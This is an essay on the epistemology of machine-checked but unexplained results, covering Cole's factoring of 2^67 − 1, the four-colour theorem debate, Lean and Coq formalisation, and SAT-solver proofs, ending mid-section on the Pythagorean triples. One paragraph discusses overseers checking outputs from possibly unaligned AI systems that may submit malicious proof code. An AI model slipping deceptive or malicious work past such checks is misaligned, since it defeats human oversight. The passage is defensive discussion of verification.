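# Verified but unexplained machine results and the value of human understanding

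## Being right, being checked and being understood

A checked but unexplained result is one that has passed a procedure designed to reject wrong answers, although nobody can say why it holds. Computers now produce such results in several fields. An early case in mathematics came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports a far larger case from November 2026, when several checking programs accepted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Chess players consult databases and programs that give the best moves without reasons. Drug researchers use software that predicts which molecules are worth testing.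 In all these cases, somebody has to decide how far to rely on an answer that no one can explain. That decision requires separating whether the answer is right, whether it has been checked and whether anyone understands it, which people often fail to do when they talk of "knowing" the answer.

### Finding an answer and checking one

In October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, presented the two factors of a 21-digit number to the American Mathematical Society:

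2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In Corry's account (*From number theory to e-commerce*, 2015), Cole went to the board, silently multiplied 2 by itself repeatedly, and then subtracted 1.

The search for those factors was long. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, started from a theorem that when p is an odd prime, every factor of 2^p − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by p. He used further facts about remainders to narrow the candidates to numbers that leave 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608. He sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found nothing, because the smaller factor is about twelve times larger than that. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which splits into (a − b) × (a + b). From conditions on the remainders of a, he found that a had the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384,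 with x a whole number, and sifting with five more primes left x = 287. This gives a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783, so the first factor is a − b and the second is a + b.

A reader can check Cole's answer by hand without any of this, by multiplying 193,707,721 by each of the twelve digits of the other factor, adding up the twelve rows and comparing the total with 2^67 − 1. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether Cole was careful or lucky. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning data supplied with an answer that lets someone else check it without repeating the search. A computer now finds these factors in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*. For much longer numbers, the search becomes hard again while the multiplication stays easy.

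The same gap appears outside arithmetic. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole set of constraints at once. Take three constraints: "A or B", "not A, or C", "not B, or not C". Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all of them, and anyone can confirm that in a moment. With 67 variables in place of three there are 2^67 possible settings to search, yet checking a proposed one still means going down the list of constraints once. (A report that no setting works is a different matter, because no single setting can certify it.)

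Cole's product does not explain why 2^67 − 1 is composite. For some numbers of the same form, there is an explanation. Since 15 = 3 × 5, the number 2^15 − 1 equals 8^5 − 1, and schoolbook algebra factors any x^5 − 1 into (x − 1) × (x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x + 1). With x = 8, the factors are 7 and 4,681. Someone who follows the argument can tell without any search that 7 also divides 2^21 − 1, and that 2^n − 1 is composite whenever n is. The argument does not apply to 2^67 − 1 because 67 is prime. The theorem about remainders restricts the form a factor can take (Cole's smaller one is 67 × 2,891,160 + 1), but it does not show that one exists, since it also applies to the prime exponent 89, and 2^89 − 1 is prime.

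### Truth, justification, knowledge and understanding

A claim can be true even if nobody can tell that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of a tossed coin that may have landed heads even though nobody looks at it. In the same sense, 2^67 − 1 had its two factors long before 1903.

Justification concerns a person's grounds for a belief. Some philosophers hold that it depends on the evidence the person has. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs. On both accounts a justified belief can be false. For example, before Cole, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that his calculations indicated 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite, that is, products of smaller numbers. Cole supposed that Lucas had used his own test for primes, which can show that a number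 is composite without finding a factor. Lucas was right about the first number, but in 1911 Ralph Ernest Powers, an American amateur, showed that the second is prime. A reader who trusted Lucas therefore had the same grounds for a true belief about 2^67 − 1 as for a false belief about 2^89 − 1.

Did that reader know that 2^67 − 1 was composite? On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Few philosophers now think this is sufficient, because a justified belief can be true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, from about 770, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. They had reason to believe there was water there, and they were right, but they did not know it. The reader of Lucas is in a similar position, or at least a less secure one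 than a reader who multiplies out Cole's factors and so checks the result directly.

A correct claim can also come with a bad proof. P. Seelhoff had argued correctly that 2^61 − 1 is prime, but Cole found his proof "hardly satisfactory" and confirmed the result with his own computation.

Understanding is a person's grasp of why something holds, and it shows in the ability to adapt the reasons to new cases. An explanation is the account that such a person grasps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) uses the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the contrasting example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a great deal but understands very little. By this measure, someone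 who can extend the argument for 2^15 − 1 to 2^21 − 1 understands why those numbers are composite. Multiplying out Cole's factors shows a person that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but gives them no reasons to apply to the next prime exponent.

Knowledge is also easier to pass on than understanding. One person can let another know that a train arrives at 4:15 by saying so, whereas a teacher who explains diabetes cannot be sure that the class will understand it as the teacher does. Philosophers dispute how deep this difference goes, because some explanations seem to be understood at once, as when someone arrives late and says "traffic". But with long, unfamiliar arguments, understanding is clearly hard to pass on. For example, a machine can send a certificate in seconds, but its recipients may need months of work before any of them understands the result.

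### What different checks establish

Few results come with a certificate as short as Cole's. For longer arguments, mathematicians increasingly use a proof assistant, which is software in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a machine can check every step. The best known is Lean, which separates the search for a proof from the checking. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step is valid. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a mistake in the more elaborate tools that help construct a proof cannot get a false theorem accepted.

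The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, which is the exact version of a claim in the proof assistant's own language. That statement can differ from what its writer meant. Suppose someone defines a natural number n as odd when n = 2k − 1 for some natural number k. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, and with k = 0 the definition makes zero odd. The kernel would then accept a valid proof that zero is odd. People therefore have to read the statement even when they cannot read the proof. For a famous problem, they can do this well before a proof exists. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof of it.

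A check may cover only some of the cases a claim is about, or all of them. For example, someone might guess that 2^p − 1 is prime for every prime p. The exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 3, 7, 31 and 127, which are all prime. But the exponent 11 gives 2,047, which is 23 × 89, so the guess is false despite the early successes. If the guess had been only about prime exponents below 10, the same four calculations would have proved it, because there are no other cases. No computer could check every case of the claim that 2^n − 1 is composite whenever n is, because there are infinitely many, but algebra proves it for all of them.

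A theorem is supported by a proof that covers every case. A tablebase is a database that gives the exact value (win, draw or loss) of every chess position with a small number of pieces, and those values come from exhaustive computation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted in training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. When a network recommends a chess move in a full middlegame, the evidence for the move is the network's track record.

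| Result | What backs it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A proof of every case | The statement may not match the intended claim; the checker may have a bug |
| A tablebase move | Exhaustive computation | The program or the stored data may contain an error |
| A neural network's move | A record of games and test positions | The position may be unlike those in the record |
| A predicted drug | Laboratory tests, then trials on a sample of patients | Other patients, doses or periods may give other results |

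The kinds mix in practice. Appel and Haken's proof contained a large exhaustive computation. Anyone who relies on a proof checker also relies partly on its track record, since Lean, like other software, has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual safeguard. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. There is still much stronger reason to trust a theorem that has passed several such checkers than a drug that has passed its trials, because the possible faults lie in a small program and a short statement, which people can inspect.

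### Whether a sound check is enough

One position is that a result needs only a sound check to be accepted. De Moura (2025), the creator of Lean, argues that fear of mistakes holds back progress, and that people can work together with confidence once a machine has verified every step. Ordinary experience supports this position. Most of what anyone knows, from train times to the boiling point of water, came from a source they had reason to trust, without an explanation of why it is so. Human reading is also an imperfect check, as Seelhoff's proof illustrates, and the feeling of having understood something is even less reliable. The psychologist Frank Keil, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gains lift when they are badly wrong. Accepting only what somebody feels they understand would therefore mean accepting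 errors and rejecting truths.

The opposing position has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, a result nobody understands is not yet knowledge. This idea goes back to Aristotle, for whom *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", required a grasp of a thing's cause. In the weaker form, the result may well be knowledge but is not yet enough, because such knowledge was never the purpose of the work. Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said much the same of the Riemann Hypothesis, which almost nobody had doubted: "We really wanted to know why it was true" (quoted in Hindustan Times, 2026).

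Cole's factors are awkward for the stronger form, because it is hard to deny that a person who has multiplied them out knows that 2^67 − 1 is composite, even without knowing why. A defender can reply that this person has at least followed every step. Cole's check is surveyable, meaning that a human can read it and check it as a whole, and a proof of 17 million lines is not. The reply has some force, but it changes the complaint from the lack of an explanation to the lack of a human reader. Many people can read a proof without any of them learning why its conclusion holds.

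Someone can hold the weaker form and still agree with de Moura about what to believe, because the weaker form concerns when the work is finished. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that understanding is the goal. He still defended releasing the Riemann proof before its author fully understood it, as Hindustan Times reports, and wrote that work on the problem could now begin.

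People who oversee AI systems have less time to wait for an explanation. A system may give them a theorem, a piece of software, a drug candidate or a plan, reached by a search that no person followed, and they have to use it or refuse it. For theorems, there is already a procedure that doesn't require trusting the producer. Lean's reference manual recommends it for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI" (systems whose aims may diverge from those of the people they serve). A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment, and a separate tool checks whether the submitted proof establishes that statement, while keeping any malicious code contained. The procedure depends on a specification, an exact statement of what a result must satisfy to count as correct or acceptable. Nobody has written one for a safe drug or a harmless plan, and medicine has no counterpart to Lean. In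 those cases, overseers have tests and track records, and they need to decide how much of either would justify acting on a result that nobody can explain.

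## The four-colour proof and whether a proof must be readable

Mathematicians faced a decision of this kind in July 1976, when Appel and Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced their proof of the four-colour theorem. People could read part of the argument, but no one could check the rest without a computer. The question had been open since 1852, when Francis Guthrie, a former student at University College London, noticed that he needed only four colours for a map of the English counties. In the theorem, two countries are neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, and every country is in one piece.

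### How the proof works

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. It was wrong, but Appel and Haken describe their own method as an extension of its correct parts. Kempe argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for every map with fewer countries than that one. He set out to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

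It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. Suppose such a map has F countries, E borders and V corners. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3V = 2E. Combining the two equations gives 2E = 6F − 12. Since each border belongs to two countries, the average country has 2E/F borders, or 6 − 12/F, which is less than six. Every map therefore contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. These four cases form an unavoidable set, which is a list of arrangements of which every map must contain at least one.

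Kempe then tried to show that each of the four arrangements is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. This is easy for a country with three neighbours. You can shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it the colour that its neighbours lack.

A country's four neighbours may already use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Kempe followed the chain of connected red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free for the middle country. If it does, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour leaves blue free.

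For five neighbours, Kempe made two such swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that this does not always work, but he could not repair the proof. Later mathematicians repaired it by using larger groups of countries, called configurations, in place of the single country with five neighbours. Every map contains at least one configuration from an unavoidable set, and a smallest counterexample cannot contain a reducible configuration. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, then no smallest counterexample exists, so four colours are always enough.

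Proving that a set is unavoidable requires a method called discharging, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, illustrates it with a result Paul Wernicke proved in 1904. If every country in a map has at least five neighbours, then the map contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

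To prove this, suppose that a map contains neither. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k, so that the total charge is 6F − 2E, which is 12. Now let each five-neighbour country pass one fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours. It receives nothing, because all its neighbours have at least seven neighbours, so it ends with zero. Countries with six neighbours start with zero and also receive nothing. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and could become positive only if at least six of them were five-neighbour countries, but then two of those would be adjacent. A country with k neighbours, where k is eight or more, receives at most k/5, so its final charge is at most 6 − 4k/5, which is negative. No country therefore has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

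Neither of Wernicke's configurations turned out to be reducible, so mathematicians had to look for larger ones. In 1913 George Birkhoff found that a diamond of four countries with five neighbours each is reducible. Six countries form a ring around the diamond, and there are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 extend after some swaps. A person can work through 31 cases, but a ring of 12 countries has 22,144 colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291.

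### What people checked and what computers checked

Appel and Haken needed configurations with rings of up to 14 countries. They began in 1972 with a program that did the discharging, and for three years they used its output to improve their procedure. In late 1975 they abandoned the program because each structural improvement would have required a major rewrite. They did the final discharging by hand. The final procedure had 487 rules and required them to analyse about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries with positive charge.

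The computers tested reducibility, using programs that Appel and Haken developed with John Koch, a graduate student. The programs tested more than 2,000 configurations, of which the published proof used 1,482. The work took 1,200 hours on three machines. Appel and Haken thought that someone could check the discharging by hand in a couple of months. But Wilson reports that they estimated it would take a person about five years of full-time work to check the computer output for one of the harder configurations.

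Most of the trouble was in the part that people could read. Laurel Appel, one of the relatives who helped with the checking, went through 700 pages of detailed work and found about 800 mistakes, mostly misprints. The journal's referees checked the discharging from the authors' notes and used an independent program to check the reducibility. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, worked through about 40 per cent of the discharging part for a master's thesis and found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct. As far as the experts knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

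In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, gave up after a week and spent a year producing their own. They kept the overall method but reduced the set to 633 configurations and the discharging rules to 32. They also used computers for both halves of the work. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the computer argument for unavoidability runs to about 13,000 lines. A person can read and check any one of them, but Thomas admitted that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to check them all. Two of his students and a student of Bojan Mohar wrote independent programs that confirmed the results.

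The newer proof thus left people less to check by hand and gave them better reason to accept it. Thomas conceded that readers still had to trust the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) and the hardware. He thought a human checking the same number of cases was far more likely to make a mistake than every system was to produce the same machine error.

### Tymoczko's argument

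In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem should change how people think about mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument in roughly these steps:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is convincing, surveyable and formalisable, meaning that someone could in principle write it out in a formal system.
2. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime.
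3. Mathematicians believe the calculations because they trust a machine, and they trust the machine because of experience with its hardware and programs.
4. They therefore know the theorem by something like an experiment. Either it has no proof in the traditional sense, or the concept of proof has changed.

Tymoczko chose the second option. He accepted the theorem and called it the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori, or on the basis of experience. Philosophers have traditionally held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience, even if learning the concepts does. In his view, mathematics now included experiments and was open to experimental error, so mathematicians could no longer claim that it was more certain than natural science.

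Some mathematicians drew a harsher conclusion. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, quotes Paul Halmos, who trusted the computer proof no more than the word of a reputable fortune teller. Pierre Deligne, a Fields Medallist, said he believed in a proof if he understood it. Halmos also complained that people learn nothing from the computer proof. His complaint is about missing explanation, whereas Tymoczko's argument concerns only the fact that no one has read the whole proof.

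### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He held that people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and that being able to survey it is not part of what makes it a proof. He pointed out that when a student can't follow a good mathematician's complicated argument, nobody concludes that the argument is a proof in a different sense. If a computer uses the same methods of inference as people do, its output is a proof in the old sense even if no mathematician can follow it, and doubts about errors concern whether that proof is correct.

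Teller's answer to the claim that the concept of proof had to change is convincing. If a proof had to be surveyable by definition, an argument could become a proof or stop being one as human lifespans and patience changed. But his answer does not settle how anyone knows that a correct proof exists in this case. Someone who has not followed the steps needs other grounds to believe they are valid, and Tymoczko's claim that these grounds come from experience still stands.

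Secco and Pereira show that Tymoczko uses the word "surveyable" loosely, sometimes to mean that a reader can take in a proof at a glance, sometimes that they can check it step by step, and sometimes that they can do the calculations by hand. They borrow the philosopher Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see that the steps together prove the theorem. The four-colour proof does well on the global test. A reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would rule out any counterexample, and can see what a program has to do to test one configuration. But no reader can go through the hundreds of thousands of colourings.

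That makes the proof less unusual than Tymoczko suggested. The mathematician Ted Swart observed that proofs by cases all have the same form. Someone shows that the theorem holds if certain cases have a certain property, lists the cases, and confirms the property for each. The cases may be few enough to check in one's head or so many that only a computer can check them all. By this standard, Birkhoff's 31 colourings and the 199,291 colourings of a larger ring differ only in number. The number still matters because it determines whether a reader can confirm the result personally or has to rely on something else.

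### Whether trust in a machine makes the knowledge empirical

In their 1980 reply, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer calculation brings in empirical trust, but denied that this was new. They argued that ordinary calculation also has an empirical ingredient, whoever does it. Someone who multiplies Cole's two factors relies on having copied the digits correctly and on being good enough at long multiplication, and the evidence for both comes from experience. If such reliance makes a result experimental, then a great deal of mathematics was experimental long before 1976.

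Tymoczko could welcome this reply, since it gives up the a priori status of many more theorems than his own argument did. But it takes away his reason for treating the four-colour theorem as a turning point, and it lets us compare degrees of trust, which his argument tends to obscure. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz agreed with him that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but held that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a human's. A result that depends on experience can still be more certain than one a tired person has derived by pure reasoning, and the error counts in Appel and Haken's manuscript support Prawitz on this point.

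Using a machine also does not turn the argument itself into an experiment. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) makes this point with the Riemann Hypothesis, which was then unproven. Extensive numerical calculations suggested that it was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations only sampled an infinite range, whereas Appel and Haken's programs covered every case their argument required, so the only empirical question is whether the programs ran as intended.

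Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, challenged the claim that knowledge gained by relying on a machine must be a posteriori. His 1998 paper builds on an earlier argument about learning from other people. Burge separates what a person needs to acquire knowledge from what justifies it. A mathematician needs eyesight to read a proof, but eyesight is not among the grounds for the theorem. In a long deduction, the mathematician also needs memory to retain earlier lines, but need not add a premise that memory is reliable. Burge holds that people are similarly entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. This entitlement comes from reason, not experience, although people need their senses to take in the message. He extends the entitlement to computers, so on his view someone could know a theorem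 a priori from a machine's output.

The proviso about doubt matters a great deal in the four-colour case. In 1976 people had good reasons to doubt a large program written for one purpose, since such programs often contain mistakes. Mathematicians answered those doubts by writing other programs and comparing results, which is evidence from experience. A defender of Burge can say that this evidence only removes the doubt, and that the original entitlement still justifies the belief. But then the label "a priori" describes little of what the mathematicians needed to do before they could reasonably believe the theorem.

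Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord (2007) also argue that computers can give us a priori knowledge, but for a different reason. They say Tymoczko conflates searching for a proof with checking it. If the search ends in a complete formal proof, a reader needs to trust only a small, simple checker, such as Lean's kernel, that is the same for every theorem. In their view, this justification is not fundamentally different from the kind a surveyable proof provides.

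Their reply reduces how much anyone has to trust, whether or not the remainder counts as a priori. But it does not fit Appel and Haken's 1976 proof, in which the programs' calculations were themselves the evidence that each configuration was reducible, not just an aid to the search. Readers could repeat those calculations or write new programs, but they had no complete formal proof to give to a general-purpose checker. Arkoudas and Bringsjord had in mind a newer proof, which Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed in 2005.

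### What Gonthier's formalisation settled

Gonthier wrote the whole proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. In *Formal Proof* (2008), he explained why he thought the earlier checks inadequate. Running the same code many times gives little assurance, because the most common source of "computer" error is the programmer, whose mistakes recur on every run. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the code by Robertson and his colleagues was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had stated correctness properly. He concluded that only a formal proof of the entire theorem would answer that.

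For the reducibility half, Gonthier wrote a program that tests a configuration and proved once, in Coq, that whenever the program answers "true" the configuration really is reducible. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations. A configuration with a ring of 14 involves about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 are of that size, yet each takes only a few lines in the formal proof. Coq does the calculation without recording its steps. People who accept the result must therefore trust Coq to run programs correctly as well as to check inferences, so the trusted part is not quite as simple as Arkoudas and Bringsjord's description suggests. (How proof checkers can fail is a subject for the next sections.)

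A sceptic still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the four-colour theorem. Gonthier first proved a version about abstract structures called hypermaps, but then realised that a reader would have to work through about 5,000 lines of technical mathematics to see that it was about maps. So he also proved a version stated directly in terms of regions in the plane. Its definitions take about 40 lines of elementary topology, plus about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers, all of which a mathematician can read in an afternoon.

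After this, the theorem's correctness is no longer in serious doubt. The formalisation covers both halves of the newer proof by Robertson and his colleagues, so nobody has to rely on Appel and Haken's discharging by hand or on special-purpose programs that no one has proved correct. Tymoczko's second step remains true, since no one can survey the proof. His third remains true in a reduced form, because people trust Coq and the hardware on the basis of experience. But these facts no longer support his suggestion that the theorem is less certain than others, since few long proofs that people check only by reading have passed a test this strict.

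The formalisation also produced some understanding. Gonthier had to make every step explicit, which led him to what he believed was a new definition of planarity, the property of fitting on a flat surface without crossings. In one place, his formal proof was simpler than the informal argument behind it. These discoveries clarify the structure of maps and of the proof, but they don't explain why four colours are enough in any way that avoids the list of configurations.

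Mathematicians still have no such reason. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, state that every correct proof so far has used a computer. They prove a stronger result than the original theorem by showing that, in large maps, the number of places where one can simplify the colouring problem grows in proportion to the map's size. This allows much faster colouring. For a map with n countries, Appel and Haken's method takes time proportional to n⁴, the method of Robertson and his colleagues n², and the new method n log n.

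Inoue and colleagues use more than 8,200 configurations to get this result, and they remark that no human needs to look at them. They want people to read and verify everything, including the argument that the programs test the right things, except the running of the programs. They have no formal proof, partly because a proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of C++, the language of their programs. In Bassler's terms, they aimed for global surveyability and left local checking to machines.

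A shorter list of configurations is unlikely to make the proof possible to check by hand. In the 1960s Edward Moore constructed a map in which every reducible configuration has a ring of at least 12 countries. Any proof by this method must therefore include at least one ring of that size or larger, with at least 22,144 colourings to consider. Wilson concludes that a proof without a computer will need new ideas, which nobody has yet found.

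## Proofs by exhaustive search that no one can read

In the four-colour proof, people listed the cases and computers checked most of them. Programs can now choose the cases too, and some of the resulting proofs are so long that a person could read only a tiny fraction of one. The method is easiest to see in a problem with only five numbers.

However the numbers 1 to 5 are coloured red or blue, some sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, where a and b may be equal. If 1 is red, then avoiding such a sum requires 2 to be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 to be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 5 must be blue, because 1 + 4 = 5, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But this makes 2 + 3 = 5 all blue. If 1 is blue, the same argument applies with the colours swapped. Colouring just the numbers 1 to 4 red, blue, blue, red avoids such a sum.

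The highest number that k colours can reach is called "Schur number k", after Issai Schur, who studied this problem early in the twentieth century. Mathematicians already knew that it is 4 for two colours, 13 for three and 44 for four. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) showed that it is 160 for five.

Half of this result has a certificate much like Cole's. A colouring of 1 to 160 involves 6,400 sums, and a patient reader could check them all. For the other half, Heule had to show that no colouring of 1 to 161 works, and the number of possible colourings has 113 digits. His proof works like the one for 1 to 5, but it has so many branches that it fills about two petabytes (two million gigabytes). Mathematicians now cite the value as an established result. *Combinatorics of Schur ultrafilters* (2026) gives it as 161, following a convention that counts the first number at which every colouring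 fails.

### How a solver leaves a proof that others can check

Heule used a SAT solver. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) explain how such programs work, using the problem of colouring the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no a + b = c has all three numbers in one colour. They require a and b to be different, which makes the colouring easier. The numbers 1 to 8 can be coloured this way, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue, but the numbers 1 to 9 cannot.

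The solver first needs the problem as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 gives two clauses, "1, 2 or 3 is red" and "1, 2 or 3 is blue". The 16 sums therefore give 32 clauses.

The solver then makes a guess and follows its consequences. Suppose it makes 1 and 3 blue. Then 2 and 4 have to be red, so 6 has to be blue, so 7 and 9 have to be red. But then 2 + 7 = 9 is all red. The solver records a new clause, "1 or 3 is red", and never needs to try making both blue again.

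Next the solver keeps 1 blue and makes 3 red. If 5 is blue, then 4 and 6 are red, 7 and 9 are blue, 2 is red, and 2 + 4 = 6 is all red. The solver adds the clause "1 is red, 3 is blue or 5 is red". If 5 is red, then 2 and 8 are blue, 6, 7 and 9 are red, and 3 + 6 = 9 is all red. Every possibility with 1 blue has now failed, so the solver adds "1 is red". Three more steps with the colours swapped rule out 1 being red too. The last of them adds the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot hold. The proof uses these six added clauses instead of checking all 512 colourings one by one.

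The proof file lists the added clauses in order. To check a clause, a separate program assumes it is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For "1 or 3 is red", it colors both numbers blue and arrives at 2 + 7 = 9 with all three numbers red. The checker never guesses, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

A solver can halve its work by assuming at the start that 1 is red. That assumption does not follow from the clauses, since swapping the colours in any solution gives another solution with 1 blue. The usual file format for such proofs, DRAT, allows the step if the checker can confirm that it does not turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one.

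Hard problems need a further stage, known as cube-and-conquer, in which one program splits the problem into cases and another solves each case by learning clauses. To choose a split, the first program tests variables by setting each to true and then to false and following the consequences, and it picks one that simplifies the problem a lot either way. Heule's run had 10,330,615 cases. He also fixed the order of the colours, so that 1 gets the first colour and 2 the second. His proof then uses the small result that two colours are not enough for 1 to 5, which means that one of 3, 4 and 5 must have a third colour.

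Heule's proof has three parts, which show that fixing the order of the colours loses no solutions, that every case is impossible, and that the cases together cover every possibility. He checked all three with a program that had been formally proved correct. Finding the solution took 14 years of processor time, and preparing and checking the proof took 36. The only part he did not check with a theorem prover was the translation of the problem into clauses, about a dozen lines of code that a person can read.

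Some large searches leave no proof file. Michal Kouril and Jerome Paul used several computer clusters and special hardware for months to find the smallest n for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to n in two colours contains six evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. Their answer was 1,132. As Heule and Kullmann point out, the computation produced no proof, so others cannot verify the answer without repeating the search.

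### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

A harder problem replaces sums with sums of squares. Is it possible to colour each positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour? Colouring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue fails, because 6² + 8² = 10² and all three numbers are blue. In the 1980s, the American mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution.

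Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the answer is no. A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. Schur had already proved that colouring must fail somewhere for sums, so a computer only had to find where, but nobody had known whether it must fail for squares.

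They began by removing numbers that could not affect the answer. If a number belongs to only one triple, you can colour the other two first and then give it a colour that keeps all three from matching. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. They fixed the colour of the number 2,520, which belongs to more triples than any other, and split the problem into a million cases. The search took about two days on 800 processors.

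The proof was almost 200 terabytes, and still 14 terabytes after ordinary compression, so the team published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they split the cases. The certificate spares the recipient from choosing the splits, which took 21,900 of the original 35,100 processor hours. But it is weaker than Cole's factors, because a solver still needs about 13,000 hours to regenerate the proof and a checker needs another 16,000 to verify it.

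A finite search could answer this question about infinitely many numbers because any colouring of all of them would include a colouring of the first 7,825. If a colouring of all the numbers had existed, no search through longer and longer lists could have proved it. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue that brute-force search can settle only statements of this logically simple kind, and that such successes do not show that finding proofs in general has become easy for machines.

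### What the size shows

*The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (CNRS News, 2016) estimated that a person would need 10 billion years to read the proof. No one could survey a proof that long, but its size in terabytes depends partly on the format. When Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp reran the computation in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), their proof took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 in another that gives the checker more detail.

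The amount of work also depends on how well the program chooses its cases. Heule and his colleagues expected to need about 300,000 processor hours with the solver's standard method of splitting the problem. They adjusted the method by hand and needed about 35,000. The size of a proof found by search is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the shortest proof, and a better search may find a shorter one.

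As with the four-colour proof, the proof's length does little to weaken the case for believing the result, because a program checks it. Cruz-Filipe and his colleagues used a checker formally verified in Coq, so readers need not trust the solver. They noted that the clauses must still correctly express the original question. *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, by Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, then addressed that condition. The program that wrote the clauses is 19 lines long, so people could also check that part by reading the code.

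### Why the threshold is 7,825

The computation proved that the colouring fails at 7,825, but Kullmann acknowledged that it had not given an underlying reason why, or explored whether 7,825 has any significance (Lamb, 2016, *Maths proof smashes size record*). Heule and his colleagues describe such proofs, from a human point of view, as "a giant heap of random information".

They did find part of a reason. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 other or related numbers, counting any fixed at the start, have the same colour in every colouring that works up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both pairs form triples with 7,825:

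5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

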